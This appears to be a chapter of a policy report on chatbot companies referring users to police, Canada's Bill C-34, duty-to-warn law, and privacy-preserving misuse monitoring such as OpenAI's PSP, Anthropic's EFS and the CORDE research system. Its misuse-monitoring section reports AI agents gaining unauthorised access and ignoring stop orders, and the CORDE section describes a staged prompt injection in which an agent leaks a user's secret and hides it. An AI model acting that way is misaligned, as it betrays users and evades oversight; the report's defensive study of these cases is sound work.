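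OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives a fuller account. Automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, flag messages. Trained staff then read these messages with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They send the most serious cases for deeper investigation, in which mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. Users can appeal against a ban, but the post describes no appeal against a referral to the police. A person whom OpenAI wrongly reports might first learn of the report when the police contact them.

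A case in Florida shows how a referral can help. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, describes a 25-year-old man who began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026. Investigators say he soon began threatening to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and he wrote that he would kill her before the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI. In May federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages, and officers checking on the woman found that he had also been harassing her directly. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but he had named a victim and a deadline, and the police reached her before any attack.

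### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios of gun violence. Staff debated whether to call the Canadian police, and some urged the company to do so, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). OpenAI's leaders decided that the messages did not show credible and imminent planning, which was then the standard for a referral. The company banned the account but told no one outside the company.

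On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then committed suicide. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. After police published the shooter's name, OpenAI also found that the shooter had been using a second ChatGPT account despite the ban.

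Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on February 24. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, said afterwards that the company had brought no substantial new safety protocols, and the justice minister warned that the government would regulate if OpenAI did not change. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI had an opportunity to prevent the shooting. He called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police.

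Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon that the company would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today. She wrote that its criteria had become more flexible because people do not always tell a chatbot the target, means and timing of planned violence. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

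O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which appears to mean before the shooting, although people often describe the looser standard as a response to it. If the revision did come first, the company had a standard that would have covered the account and did not apply it to users it had already banned. Rechecking old bans would have been much less intrusive than lowering the threshold for everyone, since reviewers had already read those conversations.

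No one knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later. Police had already visited the household several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to their owner. A report about violent fantasies might have changed how officers saw that history, or they might have filed the report without acting on it.

Seven families of people killed or injured have sued OpenAI and Altman for negligence over the failure to alert police, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026). The government of British Columbia has also sued. In September the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were conversations in which ChatGPT coached the shooter. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources.

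On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused to keep the conversations sealed, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). She set their release for December 8, with tactical advice, weapons instructions and some identifying details blacked out. OpenAI had argued that a US privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, prevented disclosure. It is also fighting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI has its own interest in keeping these records private, because they are evidence about its conduct as well as the shooter's. If the logs confirm the Mother Jones account, the main failure may have been what ChatGPT wrote, and a rule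 about calling the police would address only part of the problem.

### Bill C-34

On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would also regulate chatbots. The bill would not require chatbot companies to report anyone to the police. Two sections of the text published by the Parliament of Canada concern dangerous conversations.

Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. The section does not provide for sending the user's name or words to anyone.

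Section 58 requires each company to file a digital safety plan with a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", by which the company decides whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It must also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The company must publish the plan, leaving out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation. The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) interprets this as a duty to disclose policies and statistics, not a duty to act. A company could comply by stating that it never calls the police.

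But the law could lead companies to report more than its text requires. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* notes that the Commission could issue guidance on when services should contact police. Section 58 refers to "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's standard of imminent and credible harm. If the Commission used that wording in its guidance, companies would have a strong reason to follow it, even without a legal duty.

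Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, thinks the bill would lead to over-reporting even as it stands. In Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that a company cannot interrupt every dangerous conversation without examining all the harmless ones, and that unclear duties with penalties of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue will lead it to report doubtful cases to the police. The first point is right, although the chatbot already processes every message to answer it, and can interrupt a conversation without storing a flag or showing the text to a person. He offers no data for the second point, which is a prediction. The bill sets no penalty for failing to report, so the pressure he describes would probably come more from lawsuits like the Tumbler Ridge families' than from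 section 58.

The bill is before the House of Commons Heritage committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the responsible minister, Marc Miller, will largely decide which ones pass. Most of the debate has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hate, and less about its sections on chatbots. DLA Piper expects that the bill may take years to come fully into force, even if it passes quickly.

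The bill also leaves much undecided. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, his testimony of December 1, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) supported a legal duty on companies to act responsibly but counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a Commission that does not yet exist. AI safety advocates have a similar complaint. In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details.

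### Transparency or a duty to warn

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, written soon after the shooting, Geist accepts that reporting the user to police would have been better than a ban in this case, in hindsight. But he distinguishes rules about what a chatbot tells people from rules that make a company watch what people tell the chatbot. If the threshold for reporting is too low, innocent users could face police investigations. He also expects a reporting duty for chatbots to spread to email, text messages and stored documents, because companies handle nearly everything people write.

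Geist would instead make companies publish the standards they use and an annual count of their reports. If those standards proved too strict, the government could write uniform ones. Bill C-34 is close to this proposal. The bill also excludes private messaging, so the spread he feared has not happened so far.

In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Danielle Giansante (2026) argues that AI companies should have an enforceable duty to report. The post appeared on the site of CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at Geist's university, but gives her opinion and not necessarily the clinic's. She argues that a company that sets its own threshold for reporting, and faces no penalty for getting it wrong, will tend to do nothing. Banks must report suspicious transactions and health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat, so she sees no reason to let AI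 companies decide for themselves. Her point about incentives was stronger before the lawsuits, which could make failing to report very expensive. Bank reporting is also a discouraging model, since police follow up on only a small share of the reports.

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* is the best-known case on health professionals' duty to warn. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the student. They questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later he killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger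 of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist may meet that duty by warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Canada's Supreme Court set a similar standard for lawyers in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), allowing them to break confidentiality when an identifiable person or group faces a clear and imminent risk of serious harm or death.

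The case for applying this rule to chatbots is that people now confide in them much as they do in therapists, and that confidentiality should not protect a plan to kill someone. A law modelled on *Tarasoff* would also be narrower than many of its critics assume. A threat against a named former girlfriend would clearly have triggered it in Florida. The Tumbler Ridge case, which prompted the demand for such a law, might not have, because OpenAI's reviewers had seen violent scenarios without a credible plan, and no public evidence shows that the flagged messages identified a victim.

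The comparison is weakest because a therapist knows more about a patient than a chatbot company knows about a user. A therapist may have a few dozen patients, meets them in person and can ask questions when something sounds wrong. An OpenAI reviewer reads text from a stranger, who may be a novelist, a frightened teenager or somebody testing the software. Therapists also act on what patients say in treatment rather than searching for dangerous people. Lawmakers could limit a similar duty for chatbot companies to threats that a human reviewer has concluded are real, so that the law would not require scanning. American law already requires companies to report child abuse images they know about without requiring them to search for such images. The drawback is that a company could avoid the duty by not looking.

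A court may create a duty to warn before any legislature does. Like the Tumbler Ridge suits, *Tarasoff* was a negligence suit against a Californian institution that had failed to warn of a killing. If the families win, other AI companies will probably report more users, regardless of what Bill C-34 requires.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Planned violence is rare, which complicates any rule that makes companies report more people. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot has a billion users over a year, and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. Its classifier flags 90 percent of the planners and 0.1 percent of everyone else. Human reviewers then report 90 percent of the flagged planners and 1 percent of the other flagged users to the police.

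| Stage | People planning violence | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | About 1,000,000 |
| Reported to police by reviewers | 810 | About 10,000 |

The police would receive about 10,800 reports, and 7.5 percent of them would concern someone who was really planning an attack. Without the reviewers, the share would be less than 0.1 percent. Even though the reviewers in this example clear 99 percent of the innocent people they see, the police would visit about 12 innocent people for each real planner.

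Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Change | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| The classifier catches every planner | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3% |
| The classifier wrongly flags 0.01%, not 0.1% | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Reviewers report 0.1% of the innocent, not 1% | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Only 100 users are planning violence | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

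Of the things a company can control, the false alarm rate has the most effect on the accuracy of the reports. A classifier that misses nobody barely improves it. A tenfold cut in false alarms at either stage improves accuracy equally, but making the cut in the classifier is better for privacy, because about 900,000 fewer innocent people would have a stranger read their conversations. It would also save a great deal of work, since reviewing a million conversations at five minutes each would occupy about 40 people full-time for a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing material it received.

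The number of people planning violence matters just as much, but nobody knows it, and it depends on what counts as violence. Far more people threaten a former partner than plan a mass shooting, so a system that looks for all serious violence will have a higher share of correct reports than one that looks only for mass shootings.

The same method can be used to estimate the effect of a looser threshold. If, after a tragedy, reviewers reported 95 percent of the planners they see instead of 90, and 2 percent of the innocent people instead of 1, they would report 45 more planners and 10,000 more innocent people, or about 220 for each additional planner. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a mistaken report does and how often the police can stop a real attack, and people can reasonably disagree about both.

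OpenAI has published one figure to compare with this example. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which cites a company post of October 30. At that pace, it would make a little over 800 referrals a year, about a thirteenth of the number in the example. ChatGPT's audience is similar in size to the example's, at more than 900 million people a week according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*.

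So OpenAI either reports far fewer innocent people than the example assumes, or misses more of the dangerous ones, or both. Its 800 referrals a year would cover most of the 1,000 assumed planners if every referral were right, but only 60 of them if 7.5 percent were right. The company gave no breakdown. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company also gave no baseline, so readers cannot tell whether the looser criteria have increased referrals.

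OpenAI has promised regular reports from early 2027. The most useful figure in them would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat. Bill C-34 would not produce that figure, because it would have companies report how many notifications they made and to whom, but not what came of them. Only the police know the outcomes, so they would have to tell the company or the regulator.

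The October post also announced measures that don't involve reporting users to anyone. ChatGPT will give fewer details about past mass attacks and will answer more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports further cuts to practical weapons information for users under 18. OpenAI is also working on ending conversations in which someone is fixated on violence. The company can reasonably set a much lower threshold for these steps than for a referral, because a mistake denies an innocent person an answer rather than sending police to their home.

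### Whether monitoring keeps people from asking

Opponents of scanning argue that people will stop asking about sensitive subjects, including their own violent or suicidal thoughts, if they know someone may read their conversations. Research supports part of this argument, but most of the studies predate chatbots.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "jihad". Traffic to them had been rising until June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the NSA's internet surveillance. It then fell by nearly 30 percent and did not return to its earlier trend in the following year. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that, after the revelations, people also made fewer Google searches for terms that raters considered likely to get someone into trouble with the government.

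Both studies measured people's behavior, which is better evidence than their own reports of it. But neither could randomly assign who learned about the surveillance, so another change in the news during those months may explain part of the decline. The studies also cannot distinguish a student who became nervous from a would-be attacker who became careful. The student's nervousness is the harm critics worry about, while supporters of monitoring might count the attacker's caution as a benefit, or as a lost chance to catch someone.

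A randomised experiment bears more directly on whether people seek help. In a 1997 study in the medical journal JAMA, Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 Californian high school students listen to a recording of a doctor's visit and imagine themselves as the patient. The doctor did not mention confidentiality in one version, promised it without exceptions in another, and in a third promised it but explained that she would have to act if the patient were in danger.

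| What the doctor promised | Students willing to come back |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidentiality with exceptions | 62% |
| Complete confidentiality | 72% |

A promise of confidentiality with an exception for danger did about ten percentage points worse than an unlimited promise, but still better than no promise. By analogy, a chatbot company that must sometimes break confidentiality would do better to explain clearly when it does so than to mention it in the middle of a long post. However, the students were only imagining a visit to a doctor, whom patients may trust more than a technology company.

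The most direct evidence on a duty to warn comes from Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014), which compared American states that adopted a mandatory duty for therapists at different times with states that did not. It found that the duty raised homicides by about 5 percent. Edwards suggests that patients stop talking about violent thoughts, or that therapists avoid patients who have them. The estimate should be treated with caution because people in therapy probably commit only a small share of all homicides, so their behaviour would have to change enormously to move a state's total by 5 percent. States that adopted the duty may also have differed in other ways. Still, the study does not support the idea that a mandatory duty saves lives.

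None of this research measured what happened after OpenAI's announcement in August 2025. The company could use anonymous totals to check whether conversations about suicide or violent thoughts became rarer or shorter afterwards. Such a study would also have to account for people who moved to another chatbot or to an open model on their own computer, where no one can offer them a crisis line.

### Data a company volunteers and data a government demands

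EFF wants AI companies to insist on a warrant before giving the government anyone's conversations, to fight demands that cover many people at once, to tell users about a demand before complying, and to regularly publish the number of demands they receive. To get a warrant, the police must persuade a judge that they have good reason to search a particular person's records. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the police need a warrant to read stored email. American courts have not settled whether chatbot conversations have the same protection.

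OpenAI's written policy already meets most of these demands. For requests in the United States, OpenAI (2026) requires the government to have a subpoena or court order for information such as a user's name, and a warrant or its equivalent for the content of conversations. The request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which should exclude a demand for everyone who asked about a certain subject. OpenAI tells the user first unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, it may hand over data without a warrant.

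The company's reports show how quickly demand is growing.

| Period | Requests for content | Requests for other data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

OpenAI receives few data requests for a service of its size, but requests for content rose elevenfold in a year and a half. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content and one of ten emergency requests. The low figure for emergencies suggests that OpenAI does not simply accept police claims of urgency.

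A referral goes through none of these steps. Nobody outside the company has to suspect the user beforehand, no judge approves the disclosure, and OpenAI's promise to notify users covers government demands, not its own reports. Referrals are also missing from the counts on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, although they now appear to be more common than government requests. The government asked for the content of conversations about 73 times per quarter in early 2026, while OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and one request can cover several accounts. But anyone who read only the reports on government requests, which EFF has asked for, would miss most of the cases in which OpenAI brought a user to the attention of the police.

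Constitutional law also treats the two routes differently. As with scans for child abuse images, the Fourth Amendment does not restrict a search that an American company makes for its own reasons, but it may apply if the government orders one. Canada's equivalent, section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, protects people from unreasonable intrusion "by the state", as Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains. An American court might exclude evidence from a compulsory scan, so a legislature that wanted a duty to warn would have good reason to leave the scanning voluntary.

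A warrant rule alone leaves a gap, as Neilson points out in his criticism of Bill C-34, because a company can give police conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. The gap is justified in an emergency, when someone could die while police wait for approval, but it is harder to justify for everything else in the account. The Florida investigators received two months of the man's messages, and it is not publicly clear whether OpenAI volunteered all of them or the FBI obtained some with a warrant. A company could immediately give police the user's name and the threatening messages, and hold back the rest until a judge approved. Police would know whom to look for that day, and the user's other conversations would keep the protection that EFF wants for them.

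## Keeping prompts to detect misuse, and systems built to avoid it, 2025 to 2026

Police can obtain an old conversation, with or without a warrant, only if somebody has kept it, so how long AI companies store what people write is itself a civil-liberties question. For more than four months in 2025, a court, rather than OpenAI, decided how long the company had to keep users' conversations.

### The order to preserve deleted conversations

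The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, and other publishers did the same. They wanted to find conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and argued that people who used it to avoid paying for news were likely to delete the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output it would otherwise have deleted. Until then, OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it.

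EFF accepted that courts may order companies to preserve relevant evidence, but objected that this order covered more than 300 million people with no reasonable basis for expecting their deleted conversations to contain any. Nineteen American states and the EU give people a right to have their data deleted, and EFF listed the dangers those laws are meant to guard against: companies may sell or give away the data they keep, hackers may steal it, police may demand it, and advertisers may use it to manipulate people.

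District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the preservation order in June 2025. In October, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve conversations after September 26, except those from some accounts the publishers had identified. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. The next month, she ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million conversations with names and other identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Those conversations dated from before the preservation order and were available because of OpenAI's ordinary storage.

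Neither order affected businesses with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, because OpenAI had none of their conversations to preserve. Under such an agreement, an AI company does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them, apart from stated exceptions. For a hospital or a law firm, the best argument for a ZDR agreement is that courts and thieves cannot get data from OpenAI that it does not have. Any safety measure that depends on stored conversations reduces that protection.

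### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it said it would keep every prompt and answer on these models for at least 30 days to detect misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* told business customers that the rule was mandatory and overrode their earlier zero-retention agreements, even when they used the models through another company's cloud. They could keep those agreements only by staying on older models.

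The rule affected only organisations that had negotiated an exemption. Nothing changed for people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

Anthropic applies the rule to what it calls covered models, which it considers a large step up in ability and more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six as of November 2026, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer. Automated systems review the data by default. According to Forrester, Anthropic also promised to log any staff access and not to train models on the data.

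These protections limit what Anthropic does with the conversations but do little to restrict others. A court, for example, could have ordered the company to keep the data past the thirtieth day, as Wang had ordered OpenAI to do.

### Why the companies want a record

Systems that work with zero retention examine each request as it arrives and then discard it. This catches someone who openly asks for help with an attack but works badly against someone who divides the attack into harmless-looking pieces. One account might ask how to list the machines on a company network, a second which versions of a mail server have known flaws, and a third for a script that compresses files and sends them elsewhere. System administrators make all of these requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes a similar example, in which each request looks like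 ordinary research until someone reads them together.

An example with invented numbers shows how much keeping a record of requests can help detect misuse. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of request is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 1 in 33,000, far too low to act on. Ten such requests multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000, and raise the chance to 37 percent. A system that keeps no record has to judge each request alone, so its estimate stays at 1 in 33,000. In reality the evidence builds up more slowly, because an administrator who asks one of these questions has innocent reasons to ask the others.

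Real attacks have this structure. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked about 50 organisations, handing tasks to other agents and keeping stolen passwords from one session to the next.

The companies also want to detect misbehaviour by the AI itself. An agent may keep working after its user has told it to stop, or break into a database that nobody asked it to open. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. This monitoring is aimed at software rather than people, but the records it needs still contain people's words.

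Instead of the full text, a company could store only a running score for each account, which would reveal much less if it leaked. But a later request can change the meaning of an earlier one, and a reviewer cannot reread the earlier request if only the score was kept. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's system, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

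### The customers' objections

Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that business customers pushed back against the June rule. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic's account of the system it built in response, describes their reasons. Most customers understood why records help security, but a bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite their contracts. Rules also restrict who may see some material, such as lawyers' privileged documents and drug safety reports, and an Anthropic employee checking an alert would not be allowed to see it.

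On August 19, OpenAI previewed a way of monitoring across requests that it promised would preserve zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies' policies as competing. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced its own alternative, developed with more than 100 customers.

The Stack points out that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, though in their own cloud accounts. Some headlines reported that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement, which is therefore not quite right. Thirty days of storage at Anthropic also remains the default for every covered model. The company let eligible customers use the Fable models with true zero retention until the alternative was ready, but only for their own internal business, and it may withdraw the offer.

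That temporary offer is evidence about how necessary the rule was. For at least three months, Anthropic let some organisations use models it considers unusually dangerous without the monitoring it had called essential in June. It may have judged that a known bank using Claude internally posed little risk, in which case the June rule was broader than it had to be. It may also, or instead, have wanted to keep the bank as a customer.

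### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing (PSP). A later account, Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by an American consultancy, draws on OpenAI's technical guide to explain what happens to a request:

1. The model answers, and a classifier examines the exchange, as it did before.
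2. If the classifier finds the exchange worth a closer look, or a sampling rule happens to select it, the system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft.
3. The record stays there for 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of the records but no copies.
4. Automated systems read related records together and look for patterns.
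5. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of the suspected activity and its severity.

If a customer adds its own encryption key, OpenAI cannot open a record with its key alone. OpenAI uses the alert to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff do not see the content, even after a flag. The customer investigates using its own records and can send some to OpenAI to appeal or explain.

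PSP stores only part of the traffic, which is good for privacy but means it can miss attacks. It was built to catch attacks in which every step looks innocent, but the classifier may let those steps pass, leaving only the sample to record them. If OpenAI sampled 1 percent of exchanges (an invented rate), an attack in 20 innocent-looking steps would have an 18 percent chance of leaving at least one record and a 2 percent chance of leaving at least two, the minimum for seeing a pattern. A classifier that refers exchanges on slight suspicion would do much better, but PSP would then store more of what ordinary employees write.

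If software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, regardless of the customer's contract, because the company has a duty to report such images.

OpenAI's data terms also allow it to stop offering particular customers a model with zero retention, after written notice. The terms offer two other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where OpenAI's terms put the content | Whether OpenAI staff may read it |
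|---|---|---|
| Zero retention with PSP | Storage the customer controls | No |
| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted logs on servers OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI, for content its classifiers flag | Yes |

The middle arrangement matters because of the copyright case. In August OpenAI said customers would control the keys to anything it stored for them, so that its staff could not read it. The terms describe the logs as encrypted but also provide for human review where the law requires it. A court can order such a review if OpenAI is able to arrange one.

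OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". The option is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI in effect admits by including it that a category and a severity score are not always enough, and that the private design does not cover the cases that worry safety advocates most.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

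Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) also leave the records with the customer, keeping prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's own encryption keys, access rules and audit log. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. Anthropic's software then scans a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords.

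When the software finds a pattern, it writes a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security staff collect the report and investigate, using conversations that Anthropic's staff cannot read.

Each part of EFS is optional, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A customer can choose its own storage, its own keys, fully automated review, or any combination. A hospital's patients or a law firm's clients therefore learn little from hearing that the organisation uses EFS unless they also know which parts it has switched on.

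Sending the alerts to the customer works well when the danger comes from a dishonest employee, a thief with a stolen password or an agent that has gone wrong. But if the customer itself were planning an attack, the alerts would go to the attackers. Anthropic limits this risk by choosing which organisations are eligible, and its real-time classifiers still examine each request. Anthropic's announcement does not specify what signal, if any, the company receives from the monitoring, whereas OpenAI's describes one.

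Both systems were in use by December 2026, although neither had reached every customer who might want it. On September 22, OpenAI published a technical white paper and began introducing PSP to API customers in phases. EFS entered public beta in late November, as Kovacs (2026) reported on November 24 in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

| | PSP (OpenAI) | EFS (Anthropic) |
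|---|---|---|
| What the customer stores | Exchanges that a classifier refers, plus a sample | Prompts and answers, which software reads in a moving window |
| Where | Amazon or Microsoft storage | Amazon or Google storage, with Microsoft to follow |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer, if it chooses to |
| What the AI company receives | Category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |
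| Who investigates | The customer, which may share content with OpenAI | The customer's security staff |
| Consumer plans | Not covered | Not covered |
| Status in early December 2026 | Phased introduction since September 22 | Public beta |

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's service, the cloud company operates the EFS safeguards and the data never leave that company's systems. Anthropic knows less as a result, but the customer must also trust the cloud company.

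Neither announcement includes figures on how many attacks the monitoring catches or how many alerts are false. The companies could produce such figures without exposing anyone's conversations by staging attacks and counting how many they detect when they check each request on its own, check a sample, and check the full record. If checking the full record caught few additional attacks, there would be little reason to keep it.

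### Studying use without reading conversations

A company that only wants to know what people in general use its chatbot for can learn that with much less intrusion. In December 2024, Anthropic researchers described Clio, a system in which Claude summarises each conversation, leaves out identifying details, and groups similar summaries together. Analysts see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size. Clio has also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam from nearly identical prompts.

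Clio's users have to trust Anthropic to run it as described. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a method that requires less trust in the operator. Google applied it to Recorder, a transcription app, only for users who had agreed to share data. The phone encrypts each transcript so that only approved software can decrypt it, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) sealed off from the computer's operator. There, a small language model sorts the transcripts by topic. The results leave the TEE as counts, with a little random noise added so that no count reveals whether any one person's transcript was included.

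However, these systems add noise and set minimum group sizes to hide individuals, so they are nearly useless for finding one dangerous user acting alone.

### CORDE and the log of disclosures

CORDE ("Confine-OR-Declare Enforcement"), a research system from November 2026, is designed to let a company investigate individuals, but not secretly. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues built it at the Japanese company Acompany and describe it in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026). The model runs inside a TEE, and by default nothing derived from a user's words may leave except the answer to that user. Data can go to the AI company or anyone else only after the system has recorded exactly what is leaving, who will receive it and why, in a log the user can read.

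Much of the design prevents the company, which operates the log, from altering or hiding entries. The log runs in a second TEE and numbers each user's entries in order. When a user asks for their records, their device sends a new random number, and the log signs it together with the number of the latest entry. If that entry is number 40, the user should receive entries 1 to 40, and a gap or an altered entry produces an error. To stop the company from keeping two logs and showing the user the emptier one, the design ties the software running the model to a single log with its own cryptographic key, and the user's device checks that key before sending any prompt.

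Shiina and colleagues staged an incident to show what the log is for. A user gave an AI agent a secret reference number and asked it not to share the number. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a malicious instruction to send the number to another address without mentioning it. The agent obeyed and told the user only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing request, including the number.

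The user then complained to the company without revealing the secret. A second AI agent read the conversation inside the TEE, traced the leak to the web page, and wrote a short report that also left out the secret. The report went into the log before the company received it. The same method could help with misuse. A hundred-word report gives far more detail than "cyberattack, severity high", and an innocent user could later see exactly what the company had learned about them.

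The log adds little delay. On AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated shopping, music and other services, the system ran 723 tasks with and without the log. The average task took 154.34 seconds with it and 153.66 without, a difference of 0.44 percent. The agent made about 18 or 19 outside requests per task, and recording each one took 43 milliseconds. It completed 13 percent of the tasks either way, because it relied on a fairly weak model. A faster model would take less time between requests, so the 43 milliseconds would make up a larger share of the total.

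CORDE depends on several assumptions about trust:

- The chipmakers' TEEs keep the computer's operator out.
- Someone competent has examined the software, since most users cannot do so themselves.
- The company will not cheat in ways that leave traces, for example by recording data in a code that only it can read.
- Whoever receives a disclosure will handle it properly, because the system has no control over it afterwards.

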